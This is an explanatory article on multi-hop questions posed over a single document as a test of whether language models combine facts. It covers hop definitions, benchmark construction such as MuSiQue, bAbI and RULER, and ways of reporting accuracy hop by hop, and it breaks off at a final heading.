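# Multi-hop questions over a single document as a test of whether language models combine facts

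## What is a multi-hop question over one document, and what is it meant to test?

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on several facts, each of which is needed to find the next. Researchers use such questions to test whether language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) can combine facts or only look them up. In many of these tests, all the facts are in one document, which the model receives in full along with the question.

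A short invented passage shows the idea:

> Ilse Tarn designed the Corran Bridge. Tarn trained under Pavel Orsk. Orsk was born in Lethe Harbour. Keepers first lit the lighthouse at Lethe Harbour in 1871. Maren Holt designed the Vell Bridge. Holt trained under Josef Quill. Quill was born in Sable Point. Keepers first lit the lighthouse at Sable Point in 1894.

Each of the first four sentences answers one simple question.

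| Position | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Who designed the Corran Bridge? | Ilse Tarn |
| Second | Under whom did Ilse Tarn train? | Pavel Orsk |
| Third | Where was Pavel Orsk born? | Lethe Harbour |
| Fourth | In what year did keepers first light the lighthouse at Lethe Harbour? | 1871 |

Answering a single nested question takes all four: in what year did keepers first light the lighthouse in the birthplace of the person who trained the designer of the Corran Bridge? The answer is again 1871, but no sentence connects that year with the bridge. The reader has to go from the bridge to Tarn, then to Orsk, then to Lethe Harbour, and then to the year.

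The sentences about Maren Holt are distractors, text that resembles the needed evidence but leads to a wrong answer. Without them the passage would contain only one year, and a model could answer 1871 simply because the question asks for a year.

### Hops, chains and intermediate answers

A hop is one step of the chain, in which the model uses what it has so far to find one more fact. Tarn, Orsk and Lethe Harbour are intermediate answers, which the model needs only to take the next step. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) calls such an answer a "bridge entity". Its example is a question about the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, which the reader can answer only after working out that the singer is Thom Yorke.

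Chain length is the number of hops a question needs, four in this case. Hop position is a step's place in the chain, so Orsk's birthplace is at position three. The distinction matters when scores fall, because comparing chain lengths involves different questions, while comparing hop positions involves steps within the same question.

The steps in a chain must be taken in order. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) describes multi-step reasoning as reaching intermediate conclusions, each of which is a necessary premise for the next. Many questions labelled multi-hop don't fit that description. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" takes two counts and a comparison, and either count can come first. Other questions ask for something that meets two conditions, such as an object that is usually at hand and used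 for writing. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) calls this conjunction and distinguishes it from composition, as in asking when a certain musician's band was formed. When Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their own questions by hand, 42 percent were chains through a bridge entity. Chains are the only ones of these questions in which a later step depends on an earlier one, so they are the ones that can help show whether models go wrong as they move from step to step.

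### Composing, finding and recalling

To compose two facts is to use the result of one as the input to the other. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) writes this as g(f(x)), where f takes the starting point x to the intermediate answer and g takes that to the final one. In the same notation the bridge question is

lit(birthplace(teacher(designer(Corran Bridge))))

and the reader works it out from the inside. On the intended route, "birthplace" has nothing to apply to until "teacher" has returned Orsk.

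Finding a single fact is easier than combining several. "Where was Pavel Orsk born?" shares a name and a verb with the sentence that answers it, so matching words is enough. Yang and colleagues criticized SQuAD, a popular set of questions on single Wikipedia paragraphs, because a system could answer most of them by matching the question to one sentence. The nested question gives a system much less to match because it doesn't contain the names Tarn, Orsk or Lethe Harbour. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) describe in *BABILong* how this causes search software to fail. In a story where Mary picks up the milk and then walks to the hallway, a search for "Where is the milk?" may well return the sentence about the milk but miss the one about the hallway, which has little in common with the question.

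A model can answer some questions from its training alone, with no document supplied, which is called closed-book answering. As Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhantomWiki*, if a model correctly gives Mozart's date of birth, the answer doesn't show whether the model deduced, retrieved or remembered it. Multi-hop questions can also be asked closed-book, and some research on latent reasoning (combining facts inside the network, with no written steps) relies on such questions. But the testers then have to establish separately which facts the model knows, whereas with a document they choose the facts themselves.

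A model may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On the bridge question, it would normally name Tarn, Orsk and Lethe Harbour before giving 1871, and it can use each written name in the next step.

### Why testers use one document

The first advantage of using a single document is that the model can be given the whole text, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failed search for sources. In contrast, the system in *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) answers questions about whole novels from a few retrieved passages or summaries. An AI judge found 191 of its first 1,119 answers completely different from the reference answers, and in 36 percent of those cases the system had retrieved no passage from any chapter the question needed. Because the search failed in those cases, they don't show whether the model could have connected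 the chapters if it had seen them.

Invented facts keep a model from answering from memory, provided the invention is thorough. Editing real facts is messy. Gong and colleagues note that moving Mozart's birth to 2025 would also mean rewriting Beethoven's article, since the two might have met in 1787. They instead generate an entire population with its own family ties, friendships, jobs and hobbies, write short articles about each person, and compute the correct answers with a logic program that works from the same facts. Answers about fictional material can still be guessable, so *FictionalQA* (2025) checks for this by having a model attempt every question both with and without the fictional document.

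*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests how much familiarity helps. It takes 100 Wikipedia introductions, with twelve questions each, and replaces the names, numbers and dates with invented ones of the same type, leaving the structure alone. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Not all of these questions are chains; many ask for arithmetic or for reasoning about dates. Models that failed on an invented version gave the real-world answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases, which does not fit the explanation that they had been remembering the real answers. Scores also dropped on plain look-up questions with changed answers. Unfamiliar names seem to make a text harder to work with in general, so a score on an invented document may understate what the same model does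 with familiar material. A chain of thought did not close the gap, since a small open model trained to write out its reasoning beat its sibling by 15 points on the real texts and by 12.6 on the invented ones.

A single document also lets testers check every step. Suppose a model answers the bridge question with 1894. It has switched to the facts about Maren Holt at some point, but a mistake at any of the four hops would produce the same year. To find the mistake, the tester can ask the single questions one at a time and compare each answer with the correct one. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, designed their tasks for this sort of diagnosis. They modelled them on software testing, where each test checks one piece of behaviour and a failure points to a particular fault. They supplied the relevant statements along with the answer to every training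 question.

Finally, the length of a document and the number of hops in a question can vary separately. If fifty pages about river traffic were added to the Tarn passage, the question would still take four hops. Kuratov and colleagues did much the same with Weston and colleagues' stories, scattering their sentences through the text of real books to produce texts of up to 10 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Gong and colleagues set the amount of text by the number of invented people and the difficulty by the number of reasoning steps. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines questions of one to four hops with excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from 83 novels. Length and hops can never be perfectly separated, because a longer chain also means more evidence to find. In *NovelHopQA*, each extra hop adds a whole paragraph that the question must draw on.

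### What the restriction costs

A test on one document is narrower than research across many sources. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, argued for this reason that reading tests had to move beyond the single document. In one of their examples, from pharmacology, one paper reports that a certain protein blocks an effect of a drug, another describes a second drug that acts like a stronger form of that protein, and neither mentions that the two drugs might interact. To work this out, a person has to find both papers and notice the connection, and should also ask whether to believe them. The bridge question tests none of these skills, because the reader is given the whole passage and takes every sentence in it as true.

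Questions confined to one document are not necessarily easier than questions that span several. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports results on 372 questions that need evidence from several pages, half of them within one document and half across documents. Accuracy was 61.2 percent on the single-document questions and 75.7 percent on the cross-document questions. One proposed explanation is that the cross-document questions were often explicit comparisons, such as which of two events came earlier, so the gap may be due more to the kind of question than to the number of documents.

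### What counts as a hop

There is no agreed definition of a multi-hop question, and the same question can have four hops under one definition and one under another. Mavi and colleagues call the notion ambiguous, since a hop may be a move between documents in work on document collections, and a move between sections or paragraphs in work on long documents. Yang and colleagues reserve "multi-hop" for reasoning over more than one document and call reasoning within one document single-hop. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) also defines hops by document, counting the unique documents a model draws on, however much it takes from each, so the bridge question has one hop. The purpose was to stop repeated mentions of an entity within one document from inflating the count. Yet the paper's introduction describes a hop as a move from one piece of information to another,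 which would give the bridge question four hops.

Some definitions also depend on how far apart the facts are. According to *Storyline Trees* (2026), a question in NovelQA, a set of questions on full-length novels, is labelled "multi-hop" only if its answer combines non-adjacent passages, scenes or chapters. The Tarn passage fits in a paragraph, so its question would be single-hop. If the same sentences were spread over four chapters, the question would be multi-hop, although the reasoning is the same. Talmor and colleagues, by contrast, apply the term "multi-hop composition" even to picking out the oldest of three people whose ages are all given in one sentence.

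People who count steps don't always agree either. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) discusses a question about which of two films had the director who died first, and calls it a two-hop question that requires three steps: identify the directors, find their dates of death, and compare them. The count also depends on what the document contains. In the world that Gong and colleagues generate, finding someone's nephew takes two steps because the articles list only immediate relations, such as siblings and sons. If the Tarn passage also included the sentence "Tarn's teacher came from Lethe Harbour", the bridge question would need only three hops.

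For a single document, only the step count is of much use, since the document count is always one. But the step count records what the question writer intended, which may not be what the question requires. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) acknowledges this by calling it a "declared hop count", a design label that nobody has shown to be the minimum. The formal definition from Mavi and colleagues doesn't guarantee that multiple steps are needed either. It requires a set of more than one piece of text that together establishes the answer, but if one sentence is enough, that sentence plus any other also meets the requirement. Whether a model can bypass an intended hop has to be tested by experiment. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list recall, an unnoticed shorter path and surface cues among the ways this can happen.

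### From toy stories to whole books

This line of tests began with the bAbI tasks, which Weston and colleagues published in 2015. A simulation like an old text adventure moved characters and objects between rooms, and the questions needed one, two or three supporting facts. Researchers then turned to real text and to questions that spanned several documents. Welbl and colleagues built WikiHop from Wikipedia (a preprint in 2017, published in 2018), and HotpotQA appeared in 2018 with roughly 113,000 questions. With real articles, models could again answer from memory, or use shortcuts that later sets such as MuSiQue tried to remove. In 2019, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues went back to invented text with *CLUTRR*, a test built on short family stories. Its makers set the chain length, draw names at random and can add irrelevant facts. The test is still in use, and *Attention at Absolute Zero*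 (2026) reports results on its chains of two to ten relations. Book-length tests followed, among them BABILong in 2024 and NovelHopQA in 2025. In November 2026 Sumit and colleagues released CrossChapterQA, which has 1,853 questions over 14 public-domain books and lists the chapters each question needs. Only 170 of those questions are chains in which each link leads to the next, and the books include *Black Beauty* and *A Christmas Carol*, which a model may well remember from training.

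## How are questions built so that each step depends on the one before?

A chain of questions is a useful test only if a model has to work through every step to reach the final answer. Each step therefore needs exactly one answer in the document, and each step after the first should be answerable only with the answer to the previous one. The model also shouldn't be able to guess the final answer from its type alone.

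### Checking the bridge passage

The passage about the Corran Bridge does fairly well at making each step depend on the one before. It gives each bridge one designer, each designer one teacher, each teacher one birthplace and each birthplace one lighthouse date. We can check whether a step depends on the previous one by hiding the name that the previous step provides. When "Under whom did Ilse Tarn train?" becomes "Under whom did this person train?", both Orsk and Quill are possible answers. Hiding the name in the later steps also leaves two possible birthplaces and two possible lighthouse dates, so knowing that the final answer is a year isn't enough to identify it.

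The question would no longer test whether a model combines facts if the last sentence read "The school at Sable Point opened in 1894." There would still be two years but only one lighthouse, so a model could find 1871 by looking for the word "lighthouse", without working out who trained whom. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a HotpotQA question with this fault. It asks about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The reader is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but can skip that step because the paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel.

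Even without that change, a model could get the right answer by finding "Corran Bridge" and taking the next year in the text, because the four relevant sentences come first and in the right order. Shuffling the eight sentences would prevent this.

Models do take such shortcuts. In an example from *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a model was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. It correctly answered Hancock County, but when asked where Dismore was born, it said the question was unanswerable. It had matched the word "county" in the question to a county in the first paragraph.

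Guessing matters more as chains get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a chain of k steps with probability p^k. Suppose it can also answer the last step with probability r without doing the earlier ones. Trivedi and colleagues point out that r doesn't shrink as the chain grows, and they aim for questions where r is smaller than p^k. On the bridge question, picking one of the two years at random works half the time. A model that gets 80 percent of single steps right would complete all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8^4), so it would do better to guess. Adding three more bridges, each with its own chain and year, would cut the chance of guessing correctly to 20 percent.

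The name-hiding check also has a formal version, which Trivedi and colleagues call the MuSiQue condition. Write qᵢ for a step, aᵢ for its answer, C for the text and M for a trained question-answering model. Wherever step i depends on an earlier step j, the model must fail once the earlier answer is hidden:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden, C) ≠ aᵢ

To rule out answering from memory, the model must also fail on every step when it has no text at all:

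M(qᵢ, no text) ≠ aᵢ

Whether a question passes depends on M. A stronger model may use a clue that M missed, or have learned a fact that M hadn't, so a question that was sound in 2021 may no longer be sound.

Each step must also have a single answer, which the condition doesn't ensure and which is hard to guarantee in natural text. If the passage added that Tarn also trained under Josef Quill, 1871 and 1894 would both be correct. Every extra hop is another place where this can happen. *MARCH* (2025) had several language models label MuSiQue's training questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. In samples of 1,000 from each group, the ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 hops and the unambiguous ones 2.07. However, the models may be more likely to label a long question ambiguous even when it isn't.

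### Separate questions or one nested question

A tester can ask the four bridge questions one at a time or ask the single nested question. Separate questions show which step the model got wrong, but they also give it the steps and their order (the decomposition). The model doesn't have to work out that it should start with the designer, so a perfect score on the separate questions doesn't show whether it could have planned the steps itself.

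Separate questions can also leak answers. "Under whom did Ilse Tarn train?" contains the answer to the question before it. A model that saw all four questions at once could copy Tarn, Orsk and Lethe Harbour from the wording, and would need the passage only for the year. MuSiQue's decompositions avoid this with placeholders. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a later sub-question can use one to refer to an earlier answer, as in "Under whom did #1 train?" The tester then decides what replaces the placeholder.

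A nested question doesn't reveal the intermediate answers, and the model has to work out the steps itself. But a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, and the model may have misread the question, since nested questions can be hard to follow even for a person who knows all the facts. In one example from MuSiQue, the model must give the year in which Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court died. The woman is Marie Antoinette, her mother is Maria Theresa, the city is Vienna, and the year is 1805.

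Trivedi and colleagues measured how much one of their systems, which split a question into steps and then answered them in turn, was held back by errors in the splitting. When they gave it the correct steps, its F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, rose by 9.4 points, from 49.8 to about 59. People scored 78.0, so most of the gap between the system and people came from answering the steps. The system was a small one trained for the task in 2021, and the proportions may be quite different for current models.

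### Joining real questions: MuSiQue

MuSiQue builds long questions out of short ones. It starts with single-hop questions from five existing datasets based on English Wikipedia, each with its answer and the paragraph containing it. If 5 percent of these questions were faulty, about 19 percent of four-hop questions built from them would contain a fault, so MuSiQue filters the single-hop questions first. It removes any question on which five trained models all failed completely, which it treats as a sign of a labelling mistake. It also removes questions whose paragraphs are very short or very long.

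Next they looked for pairs of questions in which the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. The answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba, so together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The two questions had to be paired with different paragraphs, and the final answer could not appear in the first question. Three automatic checks tested whether the shared name referred to the same person or thing in both places. Human reviewers later rejected only 8 percent of the pairs.

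The makers then applied the name-hiding check. They removed the linking name from each second question and gave the question to two models, along with the correct paragraph and nine others. They dropped any question the models could still answer, since it didn't depend on the first step, and only 26.5 percent remained. For opening questions, they gave the models no paragraph, and 74.5 percent remained. They didn't run this no-paragraph check on later steps, so a model may still be able to answer some of those from its training.

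The filter made a large difference. Trivedi and colleagues tested a model that could read only one paragraph, which should never be enough to answer a multi-hop question. It scored 59.2 on a version of the dataset built without the filter and 32.0 on the actual dataset. Some shortcuts remain, since about a fifth of the later steps failed the check when the team repeated it on the finished validation questions, using models trained on MuSiQue itself.

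They assembled the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops, in six shapes. Three shapes are chains, one for each length, and the other three branch. The answer to one branching question is the year the first McDonald's opened in the country where Horndean is located. The reader must identify the company (described only as the source of the word "McDonaldization") and the country, in either order. Only the last step depends on anything earlier, so the second step isn't a second hop in the sense used for the bridge question.

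Branching is more common in the longer questions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* sampled 512 training questions of each length, and 75 of the three-hop questions and 238 of the four-hop questions branched. A comparison of three-hop and four-hop scores on MuSiQue therefore reflects branching as well as length, unless the tester keeps only the questions that don't branch.

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, of which two to four are needed to answer it and the rest are distractors. The distractors were found by searching with the sub-questions, after the intermediate answers were deleted, among only the paragraphs that other single-hop questions rely on. When distractors came from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that never saw the question could pick out the needed paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, presumably because those paragraphs looked different from the rest. With the narrower pool,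 its F1 was zero. No sub-question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appears in the test set. With an ordinary random split, a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5 on the answers, compared with 3.4 on this split.

Seventeen crowd workers then wrote the nested questions from the lists of steps. Each question also has an unanswerable twin with the same wording, but the answer to one of its sub-questions appears in none of the 20 paragraphs, which breaks the chain at that point. A model gets credit only if it recognizes which version is answerable and answers it correctly. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, because it had little way of noticing that a link was missing. The best full system's score fell much less, from 52.3 to 34.8.

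The answerable questions divide up as follows, and adding the twins doubles each number.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Validation | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

Just over half of the validation and test questions have two hops, so an overall average mostly reflects the shortest chains.

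MuSiQue is a single-document test only in a loose sense, because its paragraphs come from several Wikipedia articles and are simply given to the model together. Unlike the chapters of a novel, they don't tell a continuous story, and a name in one paragraph may have no connection with the next.

In 2021 the best step-by-step system scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A system that answered in one go scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. We would expect flat scores like these from a model that skips to the last step, but they don't prove that this one did. Scores have since risen, and Yun and colleagues report 74.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on the validation questions. That is close to the human score of 78.0, but the model seems to have received only the paragraphs it needed, while the people had to find them among 20.

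### Generating the facts: bAbI, BABILong and RULER

A program can also write the document. In the bAbI tasks of Weston and colleagues, the program turns each action in a simulated world into a sentence, varying the verb ("grabbed" or "took" the milk, for example), and takes the correct answer from the state of that world. The program allows only possible actions, so a character cannot pick up an object that another is holding. Each question therefore has a definite answer that no person needs to check.

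In an example with one supporting fact, Mary goes to the bathroom and later to the office, and the question is where she is. In an example with two supporting facts, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. The reader has to connect the football to John, then John to the playground. In an example with three, John picks up an apple, goes to the office and then the kitchen, and drops the apple there. The question is where the apple was before the kitchen. To reach the answer, the office, the reader has to work out who had the apple and then put his movements in order. Part of the task is keeping track of time, so this is not quite a three-hop chain like the one in the bridge passage.

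The answers are also easy to guess. A task typically has about six locations, so a random guess at a "where" question is right about one time in six. In 2015 a standard neural network trained only on questions and answers got 20 percent on both the two-fact and three-fact tasks, barely better than guessing. A memory network, also trained on the supporting facts, got 100 percent with two facts but 20 percent with three, because its design allowed only two look-ups. A version that could make more look-ups got 100 percent on both tasks.

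*SQuARE* (2020) reported 100 percent accuracy on all three tasks for a reasoning engine that works from the meanings of the sentences. This is weak evidence that systems can learn to solve the tasks, which is what Weston and colleagues wanted to test, and they warned against hand-coding solutions. In 2024, general-purpose language models still struggled with questions that needed more than one fact. Kuratov and colleagues found median accuracies of 99, 64 and 38 percent on questions needing one, two and three facts, before adding any filler text.

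BABILong contributes the filler. Its program inserts book sentences, in their natural order, between the sentences of the story until the text reaches the length the tester wants, and leaves the questions and answers unchanged. None of the 34 models tested in 2024 reached 85 percent on two-fact questions with filler added, and the popular ones effectively used only 10 to 20 percent of the text they could take in.

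Tasks that require more facts also have longer stories. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) reports that the average bAbI story has 6 sentences in the one-fact task, 15.5 in the two-fact task and 51.9 in the three-fact task. BABILong can pad all three to the same total length, but a three-fact question will still have many more story sentences. Those sentences are the main distractors, because the padding comes from novels and seldom says where a story's characters left its objects.

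RULER, a set of long-text tests from Nvidia, reduces the chain to almost nothing. In its variable tracking task, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) scatter assignments like these through filler text:

> VAR X1 = 12345
>
> VAR X2 = X1
>
> VAR X3 = X2

The model has to list every variable whose value is 12345. The document sets X1 to 12345, X2 to X1, and X3 to X2. X3 never appears next to the number, so searching for 12345 won't find it. The answer includes the intermediate variables, so an incomplete list can show how far the model followed the chain. Testers can add more links, or a distractor chain that starts from another number.

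The standard version has four links and no rival chain, so every variable in the filler text belongs in the answer. A model could simply list them all without tracing anything, and the prompt even includes the number of variables to find. Adding a rival chain alone might not prevent this, because the scoring checks whether the right names are present and doesn't penalize extra ones. But when Hsieh and colleagues added rival chains for one model, Yi-34B, it did worse, and its mistakes included naming variables from the wrong chain.

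The standard version of variable tracking was already too easy for the best models in 2024. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 99.6 at every length up to 128,000 tokens. Researchers now use it and BABILong to check whether changes to a model's memory harm its performance. *ChampionKV* (2026) uses variable tracking to test a way of compressing a model's stored record of what it has read. *STILL* (2026) uses BABILong to test an 8-billion-parameter model with a very small memory. The model's accuracy on one-fact questions drops from 100 percent without filler to 10 percent at 4,000 tokens. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a new memory design raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on one task of finding a single item among similar ones from 87 to 99, but lowered its variable tracking score from 82.2 to 62.0. Even a task as simple as variable tracking can therefore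 reveal a problem that a look-up test would miss.

### Exact control or natural text

Artificial text is useful mainly because the tester knows exactly what is in it. A program can also produce new documents if old ones leak into training data, and make the task harder once models have mastered it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used artificial documents of 128,000 tokens and varied the difficulty. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the task got harder.

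But success on artificial text may not carry over to realistic text. Kuratov and colleagues trained a model with 137 million parameters, very small by current standards, to answer BABILong questions in texts of up to 10 million tokens. They acknowledge that bAbI's small vocabulary helps trained models distinguish the facts from the filler, so some of that success comes from recognizing a style of sentence. Hsieh and colleagues say they couldn't check whether variable tracking is a proxy for any realistic task, and that nobody should prefer RULER to more realistic tests. Failure is more informative than success, because difficult prose can't be the reason a model loses track of who has the football. Weston and colleagues expect such a model to fail on real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning.

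Natural text, such as the novels behind NovelHopQA, contains the paraphrases and loose references that a useful model has to deal with. But it also contains ambiguities that the tester hasn't noticed and facts that the model already knows. Human readers of MuSiQue scored only 78.0 against the official answers, and flaws in the questions may explain some of the missing points.

Some recent tests try to combine the two approaches by rewriting natural text. Yun and colleagues keep MuSiQue's questions but replace the answer at every step with an invented one and have a language model rewrite the paragraphs to match. They then add one false chain for each hop, each branching off the correct chain at a different point. Exact-match accuracy, which gives no partial credit, fell for the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 35.0 percent on the original paragraphs to 24.8 percent on the rewritten ones, and to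 19.3 percent with the false chains. Chain lengths are harder to compare in this design because a four-hop question comes with more false chains than a two-hop one. Rewriting can also introduce errors. Tao and colleagues rebuilt MuSiQue questions with coined names in REALHOP and had people check 100 of them. Two failed, each with a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing.

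## How is accuracy reported hop by hop?

Hop-indexed evaluation means reporting accuracy separately for each chain length or hop position instead of as a single average. Researchers use "accuracy by hop" for at least four different quantities. For the same model and questions, one of these quantities can be 90 percent at the fourth hop while another is 74 percent.

### Four measures

To report accuracy by chain length, the tester groups whole questions by the number of hops they need. The tester asks only the nested question and counts how many two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions the model gets right. Gupta and colleagues report their NovelHopQA results this way.

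For the other three measures, the tester asks the steps of a chain one at a time. Suppose a model answers that Ilse Tarn trained under Josef Quill, but according to the document she trained under Pavel Orsk. In gold-prefix evaluation, the tester supplies the correct answers to all earlier steps, so the next question is still "Where was Pavel Orsk born?" In own-answer evaluation, the tester supplies the model's own earlier answers, so the next question is "Where was Josef Quill born?" If the model answers Sable Point, which is Quill's birthplace in the document, it gets no credit because the gold answer is Orsk's birthplace, Lethe Harbour. The third measure is the share of chains in which the model has made no mistake up to that step.

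In the formulas below, M is the model, C is the document, qᵢ is step i, aᵢ is its gold answer, and âᵢ is the model's answer when it worked from its own earlier answers.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by chain length | L(k) = k-hop questions answered correctly ÷ all k-hop questions |
| Gold-prefix accuracy at step i | G(i) = share of chains where M(qᵢ, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁, C) = aᵢ |
| Own-answer accuracy at step i | O(i) = share of chains where M(qᵢ, â₁ … âᵢ₋₁, C) = aᵢ |
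| Chains correct up to step i | S(i) = share of chains where â₁ = a₁, â₂ = a₂, … and âᵢ = aᵢ |

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, report both G and O, which they call "independent" and "chain" evaluation. *Compositional Self-Improvement* instead uses own-answer chains to make training data. A model answers "Who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763?", and its answer goes into a question about that person's year of death. The model's answer to that second question becomes the training label for the nested question, whether or not it is right.

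Whether models are given the gold answers to earlier questions or their own can change which model scores higher. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on conversations about a passage, where later questions often depend on earlier answers. When given the gold answers, a system called GraphFlow scored 64.9 F1, ahead of a simpler system built on BERT at 63.2. When the systems used their own answers, GraphFlow fell to 49.6 and the BERT system to 54.6. People who conversed with both systems also found the BERT system slightly more accurate.

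In own-answer evaluation, a wrong answer can make the next question meaningless. If a model says that 1871 designed the Corran Bridge, the tester then has to ask who 1871 trained under. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations, using the best of their four systems, and found that 23 percent of the questions had become invalid in some way. Some of these questions still made sense but their correct answers had changed, as with the question about Quill's birthplace.

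A tester could instead give credit for Sable Point, because Quill was born there. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) score steps this way on a task where a model keeps a running total. They count a step as right if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This score measures how reliably the model carries out each step, and it can stay high even when the chain's final answer is wrong.

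### From single steps to whole chains

S(i) follows from the accuracy of the steps. For a two-step chain to be fully correct, the model has to get the first step right and then, having done so, get the second one right:

S(2) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right)

Each further step adds another factor. When all of the model's earlier answers are correct, they are the same as the gold answers, so the model faces the same question in both protocols. If its accuracy on those chains is the same as its accuracy on all chains, G(i) can stand in for each factor:

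S(k) = G(1) × G(2) × … × G(k)

If a model's gold-prefix accuracies at four steps are 95, 94, 92 and 90 percent, the product rule gives the share of chains still fully correct as 95 percent after one step, 89 after two (0.95 × 0.94), 82 after three and 74 after four. A paper could correctly report this model's accuracy at hop four as either 90 or 74 percent.

The assumption behind the rule often fails, because some documents are harder than others. When more of the mistakes fall in the same chains, more chains are fully correct. The four step accuracies alone only narrow the share of fully correct chains to between 71 and 90 percent. The share is 90 percent if every chain that goes wrong at an earlier step is also among the 10 percent that go wrong at the fourth. It is 71 percent (100 − 5 − 6 − 8 − 10) if no two mistakes fall in the same chain. Anyone who has the answers to every step can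 count the correct chains instead of multiplying.

If every step has the same accuracy p, the rule becomes p^k. Sinha, Arun and colleagues turn this around to find the chain length at which the share of correct chains falls to a chosen level s:

k = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If step accuracy is 90 percent, fewer than half of chains are still fully correct at the seventh step. At 99 percent, that happens at the 69th step, so a small gain in step accuracy can let a model finish much longer chains. But step accuracy can change along the chain. In their running-total task, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent step accuracy, that share would still have been 86 percent after 15 turns.

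### When own-answer accuracy is higher than the product

Own-answer accuracy at a step can't be lower than the share of chains correct up to that step, since every chain without a mistake also has that step right. It is higher whenever a model goes wrong and then recovers. If r is the share of already broken chains in which the model gets step i right anyway, then

O(i) = S(i) + r × (1 − S(i−1))

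A model can recover in several ways. It may ignore the wrong name in the question and find the right evidence again. The wrong name may happen to lead to the right place, as it would if Orsk and Quill had both been born in Lethe Harbour. The model may also guess correctly. With four options, a model that guesses at random in every broken chain has an r of 25 percent.

| Step | Gold-prefix accuracy | Own-answer accuracy, r = 25% | Chains correct so far |
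|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Second | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Third | 92% | 85% | 82% |
| Fourth | 90% | 78% | 74% |

Guessing between the two years in the bridge passage would give an r of 50 percent and an own-answer accuracy of 83 percent at the fourth step. The model's accuracy on nested four-hop questions, L(4), can't be calculated from any of these figures. It could be lower than 74 percent, because the model must also work out the steps, or higher, if the model finds a shortcut.

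### The compositionality gap

A model can answer every step correctly and still get the nested question wrong. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, gave a name to the share of questions on which this happens:

compositionality gap = questions with every step right but the whole wrong ÷ questions with every step right

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models closed-book on two-hop questions. Their dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 questions, such as which currency people use in a celebrity's birthplace. According to *LLM Guided Inductive Inference for Solving Compositional Problems* (2023), the two facts behind each question had never appeared together in any text the models were likely to have trained on. A model could therefore know both facts without having seen the combined answer. The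 models often failed to combine facts they knew, and this failure rate didn't fall as the models got larger.

In later models the gap does shrink with size, though not to zero. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured it on four tasks, including finding an author's birth year from a book title and translating a word's antonym into Spanish, with 100 examples per task. The gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the drop came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between 70 billion and 405 billion. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

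The gap doesn't measure how many steps a model gets right, since it leaves out every question with a wrong step. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models reached up to 97 percent accuracy on single facts about a held-out group of people. But they failed when asked for the birthday of one of these people's friends, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday. Such a model has almost perfect step accuracy and a gap close to 100 percent.

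### Right steps and wrong wholes

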